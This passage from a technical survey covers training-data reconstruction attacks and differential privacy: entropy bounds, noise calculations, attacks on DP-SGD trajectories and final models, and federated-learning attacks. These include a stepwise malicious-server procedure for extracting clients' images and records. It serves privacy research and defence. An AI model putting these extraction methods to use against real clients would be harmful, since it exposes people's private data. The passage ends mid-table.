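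The attacker does not learn the sign of that number, so the reconstruction may be a photographic negative, but the attacker has only two versions to check. The main obstacle is the privacy noise, which adds an error in each of d directions. The squared length of the total error is of order d/ρ times that of the target's contribution. Under ordinary settings for the penalty and the loss, and with at least about as many training records as dimensions, the relative squared error is therefore at most a constant times d/ρ.

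Accurate reconstruction is thus impossible when ρ is far below d and, for this model, practical when ρ is far above d. The result locates the transition only to within a constant factor. The two guarantees also differ widely above the transition. At ρ = 5d, the Gaussian lower bound has fallen to 0.00005, while the guarantee for the attack has fallen only in proportion to 1/5.

Tests on pictures agree with the theory. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues trained the model to separate elephants from pandas on 2,160 ImageNet photographs, shrunk to sizes between 2 × 2 pixels (d = 12) and 64 × 64 pixels (d = 12,288). The attack began to work at a larger budget when the pictures were larger. When they plotted the error against ρ/d instead of ρ, the curves for all sizes coincided, with the transition near 1. Synthetic data with 10 to 10,000 dimensions behaved the same way. Each point was based on only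 six target pictures for ImageNet and three targets for the synthetic data, but the pattern was consistent across sizes.

These thresholds are very large when expressed as ε. Bun and Steinke's conversion turns ρ = 12,288 into an ε of about 13,000 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and ρ = 3,072 into about 3,450. The second figure falls within the range where the search attack of Hayes and colleagues began to work well on CIFAR-10, an ε between 1,000 and 10,000. They attacked a different kind of model, so the agreement may be partly luck.

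### Effective dimension

The pixel count overstates the difficulty of reconstruction if a few numbers determine most of the picture. Suppose all the data lie in a flat subspace of s dimensions that the attacker knows. The lower bound then holds with s in place of d and with the entropy measured inside the subspace. The attacker can also project the noisy estimate onto the subspace, which leaves the target unchanged but removes the noise in the other d − s directions. This cuts the error from order d/ρ to order s/ρ. The transition therefore moves to ρ ≈ s.

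To test this on CIFAR-10, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues trained on 8,000 pictures of frogs and trucks. The attacker found the top s principal components of the known pictures (the directions in which they vary most), for s between 10 and 1,000, and projected the estimate onto them. Again the curves coincided when plotted against ρ/s but not against ρ. With s = 10, the error stopped falling at large budgets because ten components cannot represent everything in a picture.

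A natural image therefore has no single threshold. An attacker with a little leaked information can recover a few broad components, which give a blurred version of the image, but can't recover the fine detail until the privacy budget is much larger. Whether the blurred version does harm depends on the image. At ρ = 1.05 even this limited attack mostly fails, since the bound for ten Gaussian dimensions is 0.81. The transition for ten dimensions comes at ρ ≈ 10, which corresponds to an ε of about 31.

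The lower bound covers every attack on any zCDP algorithm, including DP-SGD, but the attack is proven to work only for a linear model with output perturbation and an informed adversary. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues leave other training algorithms and non-linear models to future work. They note that if several records are unknown, the cancelling gradients of a linear model generally do not determine each one. They also leave open the case where the data lie on a curved set rather than a flat one. This case matters for photographs, because an attacker with a generative model of realistic images, discussed in a later section, may face fewer effective dimensions than principal components suggest.

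### Bounds for DP-SGD on real images

To apply the entropy argument to an actual training run, a developer needs to know how much the run leaks and how much entropy the data have. Both numbers are inputs to the theory, and Bourne and Allison supply them for DP-SGD. Their informed adversary sees the whole gradient trajectory and knows the population the records come from.

A developer can calculate a limit on the leakage before training starts, using only the noise schedule and not the architecture or the number of parameters. In the worst case from the previous section, each step yields a single number, drawn from N(0, σ²) without the target and from the mixture (1 − q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(1, σ²) with it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the second distribution from the first limits what the step reveals, and the sum over all steps limits what the run reveals. For full-batch training, this sum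 is exactly ρ nats. Sampling reduces it, often by a large factor.

Entropy is harder, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of faces. Bourne and Allison estimate it from a sample of images. Pixel values are discrete, which would make the differential entropy meaningless, so they add Gaussian noise to the values in the analysis, leaving the training data unchanged, and later subtract the noise's exact contribution to the error. No realistic sample is large enough to estimate entropy in thousands of dimensions, so they rotate the coordinates, divide them into blocks of at most 32, and compute a bound for each block. The estimator errs on the low side, and they subtract a further margin so that the final bound holds with 95% confidence.

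The output is a minimum reconstruction ratio. Developers can measure the error in pixels or by perceptual similarity (LPIPS). The table gives results for CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, at 64 × 64 pixels. The model predicted whether the person was labelled male.

| ε | Noise multiplier σ | Leakage (bits) | Minimum ratio, pixels | Minimum ratio, LPIPS | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
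| 1 | 5.84 | 0.05 | 0.888 | 0.944 | 92.3% |
| 8 | 1.15 | 1.8 | 0.696 | 0.801 | 95.7% |
| 16 | 0.82 | 5.1 | 0.513 | 0.588 | 96.1% |
| 32 | 0.63 | 13.3 | 0.131 | 0.174 | 96.7% |
| 64 | 0.50 | 33.2 | 0 | 0 | 96.3% |

At ε = 16, a budget usually called weak, no attack can get the average pixel error below about half that of the best prior guess, and the model's accuracy is one point below the 97.1% of a model trained without privacy. At ε = 8, the minimum error is between 0.68 and 0.75 times that of the best prior guess on all four datasets tested, which range from handwritten digits to 128 × 128-pixel photographs.

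The loss in accuracy is small partly because the task is easy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16, the minimum ratio is similar, at 0.523, but accuracy falls from 90.5% to 70.3%. Bourne and Allison did not tune the learning rate for each privacy budget, so better results may be possible.

The guaranteed ratios are also very low for so little leaked information. If an attacker learned only 5.1 bits about 12,288 independent Gaussian values, the ratio could not fall below 0.999. Faces are much more predictable than independent Gaussian values, but most of the gap probably comes from the method. Its largest identifiable weakness is that it counts the entire leakage against every block. At ε = 16, the CelebA calculation uses 384 blocks of 32 coordinates and assumes that all 5.1 bits could describe every block at once.

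Bourne and Allison measured this slack with an artificial release designed to help the attacker as much as possible. It publishes the number of the closest match in a codebook of representative images, rather than a trained model, so every bit helps reconstruction. Counting only the information each block actually leaked raised the minimum ratio by 0.10 to 0.33. After that correction, the best attack on the codebook came within 0.03 of the bound, so the step from information to error is nearly tight. DP-SGD helps an attacker less than a codebook does, because a noisy gradient spreads its information over every direction.

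The zeros at ε = 64 result instead from a limit of the estimator. It can attribute at most log₂ n bits of uncertainty beyond the added noise to a sample of n images, so the bound is zero for any kind of data once the leakage exceeds log₂ n. The 44,000 faces in the sample allow 15.4 bits, and the run leaks up to 33.2. If faces had, say, 100 independent Gaussian dimensions, 33.2 bits would not be enough to reproduce one, since the ratio would still be at least 0.79. A zero in the table therefore means that the method can guarantee nothing at that budget, and is not evidence that an attack would succeed.

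A real attack did much worse than the bound allows. Bourne and Allison adapted the prior-aware attack by giving it about 44,000 other faces as candidates, instead of a list that included the target, and having it output a weighted average of them. They tested it on a linear model whose gradient is the input itself. After one full-batch step that leaked 8 bits, the ratio in pixels was 0.77, against a guaranteed minimum of 0.37. Even at 72 bits it was 0.71. A better attack might get closer, because one that can only blend other people's faces cannot reproduce a new face exactly.

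### Averages and single records

These minimum errors are averages over the population, so the error for a single record can fall below them. In the tests on 100 targets from each of two datasets, between 9% and 40% of individual reconstructions had a ratio below the bound when the leakage was 0.72 bits or less. The share fell to between 1% and 11% at 2.9 bits, and to at most 3% at 8 bits. Many of these cases are probably harmless, because the ratio divides each person's error by a population average. A face close to the average therefore has a ratio well below 1 even if training revealed nothing about it.

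An average can also hide harm. By itself, a minimum ratio of 0.513 allows for an attack that recovers 74% of the faces perfectly and learns nothing about the rest, because the average squared error would still be 26% of its original value. The bounds on success probability in the previous section rule out that outcome for any face the attacker was very unlikely to guess beforehand. They provide little information about partial recovery, which the average error captures, so a developer has reason to calculate both.

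Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022) had already developed a way to score individual records in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*. They treat the target as an unknown quantity that the attacker estimates from the trained model. They use Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of different outputs change when the target changes slightly. If I is the Fisher information matrix for the target's d values, the mean squared error of an unbiased attack is at least d/Tr(I), where Tr(I) is the sum of the diagonal entries. The scores for individual records correlated strongly with how vulnerable the records were to reconstruction, and they suggested that private training leaks little about most records even when ε is high.

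Guo and colleagues also give a simpler bound that needs only the Rényi divergence of order 2 and the range of the data. For an age between 0 and 100 and a divergence of 2, an attacker's unbiased estimate has a standard deviation of at least about 20 years. But this bound does not get stronger as records contain more values. At a divergence of 8, which corresponds to ρ = 4, it allows an error of less than 1% of the pixel range in a picture of any size. By contrast, the entropy bound at the same ρ keeps the relative squared error above 0.997 for 3,072 independent Gaussian values.

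The main omission is the attacker's prior knowledge. In their usable form, both bounds apply only to unbiased attacks, whose guesses would average out to the true record over many training runs. A sensible attacker is biased and moves the guess towards the average face when the evidence is weak, because this reduces the error. Bourne and Allison show how much this matters for handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Guessing mid-grey for every pixel gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25, without using the model. Guo and colleagues treat an error of 1 as perfect privacy, and their Fisher bounds exceed 1 for every digit, so the mid-grey guess has a lower error than the supposed minimum for any attack. The Fisher figures can help rank records by exposure, but they cannot be used to certify that any record is safe.

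### Records with few possible values

Tables of personal data are at the opposite extreme from photographs. A yes-or-no attribute has at most 0.69 nats of uncertainty, which is less than the 1.05 nats that training with a budget of (8, 10⁻⁵) can release. An attacker who knows a person's other attributes may start with even less uncertainty.

In *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) studied this case with synthetic tables, which imitate the statistics of a real table so that its owner can publish them instead. Their attacker sees the synthetic table and a few facts about someone in the original, and predicts the rest. On Adult, a standard set of US demographic records, the attacker knew each person's age, sex, race, native country, education and marital status. The attacker trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many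 decision trees, on the synthetic table to predict the other attributes from these six. The score gives extra weight to rare values, and always guessing the most common value scores about 10%.

Against MST, a differentially private generator that works from noisy counts, the attack scored 16.0% at ε = 0.1, 24.1% at ε = 10 and 25.4% at ε = 1,000. Strict privacy lowered the score, but raising ε above 10 hardly changed it. The other five private generators levelled off in the same region. Golob and colleagues attribute this plateau to the generators, each of which can represent only certain patterns in the data, however little noise it adds.

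Scores for single attributes varied much more than the averages. On a table from a diffusion model without differential privacy, the attack scored 77.9% for income, which has two values, and 0.9% for a statistical weight with 8,477 values. The attacker's prior knowledge also affected the scores. A numerical code for education has 16 values, yet the attack scored 90.0% on it because the attacker already knew the person's education in words.

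Most of this success has little to do with any individual's presence in the data. Golob and colleagues ran the same attacks on people who were not in the original table, with income as the only unknown. For MST at ε = 10, the score was 62.6% for people in the table and 61.6% for people outside it. Across all six private generators, at budgets from 1 to 1,000, the difference ranged from −0.1 to 2.1 points and was never distinguishable from zero. The attacker had learned how income relates to education, age and marriage in the population, and could apply that to anyone. Differential privacy does not hide such patterns, which are the reason for publishing the table. Adding noise to protect individuals therefore does little against this kind of inference until it also damages the statistics.

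The levelling-off above ε = 10 was measured on particular generators, and the privacy guarantee does not imply it. Golob and colleagues give randomised response as a counterexample. Each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with some fixed probability and otherwise gives the opposite answer. When that probability is 0.9, randomised response satisfies pure differential privacy at ε = log 9, or about 2.2.

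## How much noise it takes, and what the attacker can see

The limits so far come from calculating how much information training can release. We can also see them in the pixels by following a single picture through clipping and noise. The damage to the picture depends on the noise multiplier σ, the number of values the picture contains, and the number of noisy copies the attacker receives.

### One image through clipping and noise

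In the attack by Ziller and colleagues, the attacker controls the model but knows nothing about the data except its dimension N. The attacker makes the model a single weighted sum of the input values and uses that sum as the loss, so the gradient for the weights is the picture x. DP-SGD clips this gradient to βx and adds noise ξ, which gives βx + ξ.

Suppose a small picture has 1,000 values that average zero and is clipped to length C = 1. The squares of the values then add up to 1, so a typical value is 1/√1000, or about 0.032. At σ = 1, each value receives noise of standard deviation 1, about 32 times a typical value. At σ = 0.01, the noise is about a third of a typical value, and the picture is plainly visible.

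The normalised cross-correlation between the original and the noisy version puts a number on this. When independent noise lands on a signal, the correlation is the square root of the signal's share of the total variance. Here the signal's variance is C²/N per value and the noise's is σ²C². The C² cancels, which leaves

√(1/(1 + Nσ²)).

For N = 1,000 this is 3.2% at σ = 1 and 95.3% at σ = 0.01. The second setting is far outside any privacy budget a developer would choose, because one full-batch step uses ρ = 5,000, compared with 0.5 at σ = 1.

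The formula gives an upper limit on the expected correlation. The true value is lower if the picture is shorter than C, because the noise scales with C rather than with the picture. It is also lower if the pixel values do not average zero, because part of the permitted length then goes to overall brightness, which correlation ignores. In tests on 100 ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, Ziller and colleagues got correlations close to the limit when C was small enough to shorten every photograph, but the limit became loose when C was larger than the photographs' lengths.

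They also rescaled one photograph to 32, 224 and 1,024 pixels per side. With C large enough to leave all three versions unclipped, the correlation was about the same at every size, although the formula's limit falls as pictures get larger. Without clipping, each pixel keeps its value and receives the same amount of noise at any resolution. Having many pixels therefore protects a picture only when clipping makes them share one fixed length.

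Mean squared error is harder to interpret. Its expected value in this attack is σ²C² plus a term for the darkening that clipping causes. At σ = 1, lowering C from 1 to 0.01 lowers the noise term from 1 to 0.0001. That term alone would correspond to a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels and an almost perfect picture. But lowering C shrinks the picture's pixel values along with the noise, so the correlation is still at most 3.2%.

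A lucky draw of the noise hardly helps this attacker. The noise contributes the average of the squares of N random numbers to the error, and such averages vary little when N is large. For 1,000 values at σ = C = 1, the distribution that Ziller and colleagues derive gives the mean squared error at most about a 1% chance of falling below 0.9, and less than a one in 10⁴¹ chance of falling below 0.5. These odds apply to an attacker who uses the noisy gradient itself as the reconstruction. An attacker who knows what photographs look like can remove some of the noise, as a later section describes.

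### Averaging over steps

The gradient of this linear model does not depend on its weights, so full-batch training sends the attacker the same clipped picture at every step, each time with fresh noise. Averaging T copies leaves the picture unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by T. The limit on the correlation becomes

√(1/(1 + Nσ²/T)).

At σ = 1 and N = 1,000, the limit rises from 3.2% after one step to 10.0% after ten, 70.7% after 1,000 and 99.5% after 100,000. The noise per step is the same in each case, so a noise multiplier is of little use without the number of steps.

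The privacy budget already counts this effect. Since ρ = T/(2σ²), the limit on the correlation is also

√(2ρ/(2ρ + N)).

A developer who plans more steps and keeps ρ fixed must raise σ in proportion to √T, and the extra noise exactly cancels the attacker's benefit from averaging. One step at σ = 1 and 10,000 steps at σ = 100 give the attacker equally good pictures. The table shows several combinations for a picture with 1,000 values, along with the highest chance any attack has of picking the picture out of ten equally likely candidates.

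| Noise multiplier σ | Steps | ρ | Highest expected correlation | Highest chance of picking from ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.03% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.2% | 38.9% |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10.0% | 97.0% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 70.7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 5,000 | 95.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

The correlation becomes substantial when 2ρ is about as large as N. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues found a transition of the same order of magnitude for linear regression, at ρ ≈ d, although the noise here is added at every step instead of once at the end.

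The calculation also indicates how tight the previous section's entropy bound is. If the attacker knows roughly the norm of such pictures and shrinks the averaged copy towards zero by the best factor, the relative squared error is one minus the squared correlation, or 1/(1 + 2ρ/N). For independent Gaussian values, the entropy bound implies that no attack can get below exp(−2ρ/N). At ρ = 1.05 and 3,072 values, both expressions round to 0.9993. When 2ρ = N, the attack's error is 0.50 and the bound is 0.37. In this simple case, a plain attack on full-batch DP-SGD does nearly as well as the bound permits at small budgets.

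### Ruined pixels and a shortlist

In the second row of the table, where σ = 1, the noisy picture has a correlation of only 3.2% with the original, and nobody could recognise it. But an attacker with ten candidates may still be able to pick the right one almost four times as often as by guessing.

A candidate picture unrelated to the training data will still correlate slightly with the noise by chance. Over 1,000 values, these chance correlations average zero and have a standard deviation of about 1/√1000, or 3.2%. The true picture's correlation is also 3.2%, so it scores about one standard deviation above the average wrong candidate. With ten candidates, this gives the attacker a real advantage, but the identification is far from certain. After ten steps, the true picture's correlation is 10.0%, while the standard deviation of the chance correlations is still around 3.2%. The true picture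 then scores about three standard deviations above the average wrong candidate and usually has the highest correlation of the ten.

More pixels do not help against this attack. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the correlation at σ = 1 falls to 0.26%, but the accidental correlations shrink to 0.26% as well, so the true picture stands out just as much. (Two nearly identical candidates would of course be hard to tell apart.)

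The attack also works better when it uses the list of candidates from the start. Hayes and colleagues compared their matching attack with a variant that first reconstructs an image from the noisy gradients, without the list, and then picks the candidate nearest to that image. On handwritten digits, the variant did far worse with lists of 2, 8 and 128 candidates. Reconstructing first forces the attacker to fit the noise in every direction, which loses much of the evidence before the attacker uses the list.

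Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) use the same reasoning in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* to work out how much outside knowledge an attacker needs. At ε = 8, an attacker can identify the target more than half the time only if other sources have narrowed the choice to fewer than 18 equally likely people. Whether that is reassuring depends on the data. Many attackers could list the 18 employees of a small office, but few could assemble a set of 18 chest X-rays that includes one they have never seen.

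### Attacks on the gradient trajectory

In Ziller and colleagues' work, the attacker chooses a model ideal for leaking images. An attacker who sees the gradients of an ordinary classifier throughout training has a harder task, because the gradients are complicated functions of the image and change as the model learns.

Hayes and colleagues' search attack deals with this by fitting one image to all the training steps at once. An image fits better when its clipped gradients have a large inner product with the noisy remainders and the sum of the absolute differences between them is small. The search starts from random noise and takes a million steps of gradient descent, with five random restarts. It assumes the attacker knows the image's label, but otherwise uses only the image size and the range of pixel values.

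Hayes and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and 1,000 from CIFAR-10. The attack began to work well between ε = 100 and ε = 1,000 on MNIST, and between ε = 1,000 and ε = 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Both experiments used 100 full-batch steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, so we can estimate the noise these budgets required. The last two columns of the table apply the linear model's correlation formula to images of the two sizes.

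| ε | ρ | Noise multiplier σ | Correlation limit, 784 values (MNIST) | Correlation limit, 3,072 values (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5.0 | 7% | 4% |
| 100 | 56 | 0.95 | 35% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 0.25 | 82% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 9,400 | 0.07 | 98% | 93% |

On both datasets, the formula gives a correlation well above one half at the upper end of the ε range in which the attack starts to succeed. This is only a rough check, because the formula describes a different model and each range spans a factor of ten. Still, it suggests that the simple signal-to-noise calculation is a fair guide to when inverting a real network becomes possible.

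The noise needed to stop this attack did not ruin the models. On MNIST, test accuracy was above 90% at every budget from ε = 10 upwards, so a wide range of budgets gave a usable model that the attack could not invert.

These thresholds are limited because they use average squared error over whole images, and an attack can do harm before that average is low. Hayes and colleagues also considered a looser standard, which counts a reconstruction as successful if a given share of its pixels are within about an eighth of the full brightness range of their true values. Pictures in which only 60% of the pixels met this test were still easy to recognise.

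Chest X-rays provide a more realistic case, because the images are sensitive and the models are large. Berrada and colleagues took a network with 72 million parameters that had been pre-trained on public photographs and fine-tuned it on CheXpert, a collection of 224,000 chest X-rays labelled with up to 14 clinical observations. Their reconstructions show a recognisable X-ray when training used no differential privacy, and noise when it did.

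Accuracy hardly suffered. Berrada and colleagues measured it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with a condition above one without it. The AUC was 89.24% at ε = 8, compared with 89.97% for the same pre-trained model fine-tuned without privacy. At ε = 1 it was 86.34%. (The best published result without privacy, from a combination of several models, was 93.0%.)

The calculation above suggests that the attack should return noise. A greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values, and at ρ = 1.05, which implies (8, 10⁻⁵)-DP, the correlation limit for the linear model is 0.6%. But the comparison illustrates only one attack. It does not measure how often a stronger attack might recover part of an X-ray, or how well an attacker with candidate X-rays could choose between them.

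### Attacks on the finished model

An attacker who sees only the final parameters has no series of noisy gradients to average. But Balle and colleagues showed that the final parameters can be enough to reconstruct a training record when training adds no noise. For linear and logistic regression with an intercept term, an informed adversary, who knows every training record but one, can calculate the missing record exactly from the fully trained model, whether or not the model overfits.

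Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a network to turn a model's parameters back into the missing record, using the substitute models described earlier as examples. They call this network a *reconstructor network*.

Balle and colleagues judged each attack by comparing its error with that of a nearest-neighbour benchmark, which picks the image closest to the target from those the attacker already has. An attack with a lower error than the benchmark must have extracted information specific to the target. The table gives average squared errors over 1,000 targets for models trained without noise.

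| What the attacker has | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Final parameters and the starting parameters | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Only the final model's outputs, and the starting parameters | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Final parameters, but not the starting parameters | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |
| Nearest-neighbour benchmark | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |

In the second row, the attack used the model's raw scores on 200 images for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10 instead of its parameters. It still beat the benchmark on both datasets, so keeping the parameters secret would not have protected the target image. On CIFAR-10, the attack also worked with a larger training set of about 50,000 images. It also worked when the substitute models used images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes.

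However, the attacker had to train about 8,000 substitute models to beat the benchmark on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. The attack is also sensitive to randomness in training. In the default experiments, the developer trained on the full dataset from starting parameters that the attacker knew, so training was deterministic. When the attacker did not know the starting parameters, the attack failed on both datasets. On MNIST, Balle and colleagues tried to fix this by training 5 million substitute models, 500 for each of 10,000 images, but the error did not improve.

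They then trained the MNIST models with DP, using full batches, a clipping norm of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The reconstructor failed even at large values of ε, where the loss of accuracy was negligible. Hayes and colleagues describe the reconstructor as failing on both datasets at any reasonable setting of the privacy parameters.

At strict privacy budgets, the reconstructor still produced sharp, realistic digits, but they were the wrong ones. It had learned to output digits, and did so even when the parameters contained almost no information about the true record. A realistic image is therefore not evidence of a leak unless it has been compared with the true record and matches it.

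These failures are weaker evidence about the strength of the noise than they seem. An attack that can fail just because the starting parameters are unknown is likely to fail under any substantial random disturbance, including noise too weak to give a useful guarantee. The search attack on the trajectory did far better at large ε, but it used a different method as well as having more access, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from hiding the intermediate gradients. A better attack on final models might close part of the gap.

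### How much hiding the trajectory helps

If the developer releases only the final model, the stated budget may overstate the leakage. Hayes and colleagues cite two 2022 papers, one by Ye and Shokri and one by Altschuler and Talwar, that prove a stronger guarantee for the final model in certain settings with convex losses, but the loss of a neural network is generally not convex.

There can be no such improvement that applies to every loss function, as the linear model from the start of this section shows. Its gradient is the picture itself, whatever the current weights. With a step size s, and after the attacker has subtracted the known records' contributions, the final weights are

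w_T = w₀ − s(Tβx + ξ₁ + … + ξ_T),

where w₀ is the starting point and ξ₁ to ξ_T are the noise at each step. An attacker who knows w₀ can subtract it and divide by −sT. The result is βx plus the average of the T noise terms, exactly what the attacker would have computed from the full trajectory. Because the noise is Gaussian, that average contains everything the separate gradients reveal about x. Hiding the trajectory gives no protection at all in this case.

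Any general theorem about final models must therefore rest on extra conditions, such as a loss with a particular curvature, limits on the weights, or an attacker who does not know the starting point. In the linear model, an unknown starting point gives little protection over a long training run, although it badly hurt the reconstructor network. If each starting weight is random with standard deviation u, this randomness adds an error of u/(sT) to each value of the attacker's estimate. That error falls as 1/T, while the error from the privacy noise falls only as 1/√T. Many developers also start from a public pre-trained model, whose weights anyone can download.

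In ordinary networks the gradients do change during training, and later updates may partly erase what earlier ones revealed. Balle and colleagues' experiments are consistent with some erasure, since they found slightly larger errors when they trained without noise for more than twice as long. But in Swanberg and colleagues' test on GPT-2, the attack on the final model fell well short of the ideal at only one of three budgets, so the size of the benefit is hard to predict. Until a proof covers the model in question, the only guarantee a developer can state is the budget for the whole trajectory. Releasing just the final model may give extra protection, but how much is unknown.

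### Noise without a budget

Attacks reported to have "survived noise" were often tested against noise that would not count as protection under any privacy analysis. Checking this requires the noise multiplier, which depends on both the standard deviation of the noise and the clipping norm. The test by Zhu and colleagues described earlier had no clipping norm, so it had no privacy budget, but we can ask what the budget would have been if every gradient had been clipped to length 1.

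| Variance of the noise | σ if C = 1 | ρ for one gradient | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 5,000 | about 5,400 | Images leaked |
| 10⁻³ | 0.03 | 500 | about 630 | Images leaked, with artefacts |
| 10⁻² | 0.1 | 50 | about 92 | Attack failed |

On this assumption, even the noise that stopped the attack gives an ε of about 92 for a single gradient. That is roughly ten times the top of the 1 to 10 range that Berrada and colleagues describe as typical in practice. Smaller variances give an even larger ε, so the leaks at those variances are unsurprising.

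These conversions depend heavily on C. If the clipping norm were 0.1, the same three variances would correspond to σ = 0.1, 0.32 and 1, and the values of ρ would be a hundred times smaller. Noise with variance 10⁻² would then give ρ = 0.5 per gradient, a privacy budget that many developers would accept for a whole run. A reader therefore cannot tell from the variance alone whether an experiment tested a weak defence or a strong one. At the extreme, noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ on gradients of length up to 1 gives ρ = 5 billion for one gradient, which permits the release of far more information than any photograph or message contains.

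Other defences add no random noise. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues compared DP-SGD with a substitute that adds a regularisation penalty to the loss. DP-SGD greatly reduced what an attacker could reconstruct from intercepted gradients, but the substitute did not. A penalty may make a model memorise less during training, but it does not by itself make the gradient random, so an attacker who knows the loss function can include the penalty in the calculation and search for the matching input as before.

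## Batch size and sampling rate

A larger batch can make a training record harder or easier to reconstruct, or have no effect, depending on what else the developer changes and what the attacker knows. The extra examples hinder an attacker who cannot separate the target from them. DP-SGD adds its noise to the sum of the gradients, so the extra examples do not dilute the target relative to that noise. If the dataset stays the same size, a larger batch also raises the sampling rate q, which makes the attacker less uncertain about which steps used the target. Experiments that seem to disagree about batch size have mostly measured different effects.

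### Masking by other examples

Without privacy noise, larger batches usually lower the quality of gradient inversion. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an attack called GRAB. The attacker passively observes one client's gradient while the client fine-tunes BERT, a language model, to classify sentences. GRAB adjusts dummy words, represented as vectors of numbers, until their gradient resembles the observed one. It alternates this with a search for a plausible order of the recovered words.

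On sentences of five to nine words, the overlap in single words between the original and recovered text fell from 87.7% for a batch of one to 45.2% for a batch of 64 and 39.7% for a batch of 128. The overlap in pairs of neighbouring words was only 13.6% at 128, so the attacker recovered many words but little of their order. Feng and colleagues attribute the decline to averaging gradients over more sentences. The true decline may be steeper, because they score each original sentence against its best match in the recovered batch, and a larger batch makes chance matches more likely.

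An attacker who can alter the model loses much less. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) simulates a malicious server that inserts an extra layer into a small language model before sending it to six hospitals. The layer has 1,000 units with staggered thresholds. Subtracting the gradients of neighbouring units isolates the word fragments that fall between their thresholds. The division described in the first section then returns the fragment exactly if there is only one, or a blend if there are several.

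Larger batches cause more of these collisions, but they reduced recovery only modestly. For hospital discharge summaries, the share of sentences recovered exactly fell from 42.1% at a batch size of 64 to 37.3% at 256. Each item in a batch was a passage of 32 word fragments. Some training rounds at 256 leaked as much as rounds at 64, so the average understates the risk to patients whose records are in those rounds. The percentages are also uncertain. When Parampottupadam and colleagues repeated the experiment, the share recovered again fell with batch size, but it was 64.7% at a batch size of 64.

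With more rounds, a malicious server can overcome masking altogether. Earlier attacks relied on units that only one example in the batch activates. Such a unit separates that example from all the others with a straight cut, which is possible only for points on the outer edge of the data. *Cutting Through Privacy* proves that, for several standard distributions with a fixed number of dimensions, the share of such points tends to zero as the batch grows.

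The attack in *Cutting Through Privacy* uses pairs of parallel cuts instead, which can isolate a point in the middle of the data:

1. The server sends the client a model whose first-layer units all make parallel cuts at different positions. It sets the other parameters so that each example contributes the same amount to the gradient of every unit it activates.
2. The client returns a gradient computed on its whole dataset.
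3. Wherever two neighbouring units have different gradients, at least one example lies between their cuts. The server places new cuts in those gaps and repeats the process.
4. Once each gap holds a single example, the server subtracts the contributions of the examples it has already recovered and reads off the next one.

The number of rounds the attack needs grows only with the logarithm of the batch size. On ImageNet photographs, it recovered the entire batch within ten rounds at every size tested. On 4,096 records of smartphone sensor readings, it recovered 0.15% after one round, 71% after ten and 99.98% after 50. An earlier attack recovered about 2% in the same 50 rounds. None of these tests used privacy noise, which would make it hard for the server to tell whether two gradients really differ. The only robust defence *Cutting Through Privacy* identifies is for clients to add noise to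 their own updates.

An attacker who knows the other records can also remove the mask. The informed adversary subtracts their gradients, so the number of other records makes no difference. Without this subtraction, the matching attack of Hayes and colleagues fell to chance with 128 other records. Those 128 gradients cannot have pointed in random directions, because in a model with 7,960 parameters, the combined overlap of 128 random gradients with the target's would typically be only about 13% of the target's own signal. Real gradients have more in common, since images of the same digit push the model in similar directions, and Hayes and colleagues suggest that this similarity hides the target.

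Masking therefore offers no guarantee, because its strength depends on how similar the other examples are and on how many of them the attacker knows or can isolate. The privacy budget does not account for masking, since DP has to hold against an attacker who knows every other example in the batch.

Ziller and colleagues recommend assessing defences on single examples. They argue that larger batches, which several earlier papers proposed as a defence, work only by making reconstructions overlap. An attacker who controls the model can prevent the overlap by giving each picture its own set of parameters. For B pictures of N values each, this takes at least B × N parameters if the pictures cannot be compressed, and the attacker can provide that many. Keeping the pictures separate is easy without DP but harder under DP-SGD, because each picture's gradient must be zero outside its own set, or clipping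 will shrink the useful part further. If the attacker manages it, each reconstruction is as good as it would be from a batch of one, so a test on single examples already covers that case.

### Noise on the sum

DP-SGD adds noise before dividing by the batch size, so the division shrinks the target's contribution and the noise equally, and averaging over a larger batch does not make the target harder to distinguish from the noise. If C = 1 and σ = 1, dividing by a batch size of 100 reduces the target's contribution from length 1 to 0.01, and the noise in each coordinate from 1 to 0.01. With a batch of 10,000, both fall to 0.0001. An attacker can multiply by the batch size to recover the noisy sum, in which the target's signal-to-noise ratio is still 1/σ.

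The developer gains a lot from a larger batch. If the examples' gradients broadly agree, their sum grows with the batch size while the noise stays the same, so the model is trained on a less noisy average gradient. But in any step that includes a given record, that record is exactly as exposed as it would be in a smaller batch.

An experiment can give a different impression if it adds noise of a fixed size to the averaged gradient. Suppose the client clips each example's gradient to length 1, averages the clipped gradients, and adds noise with standard deviation 0.01 to every coordinate. One record can change the average by at most 1 divided by the batch size, so the noise multiplier σ rises in proportion to the batch size.

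| Batch size | Noise on the average | Noise multiplier σ | ρ for one full-batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5,000 |
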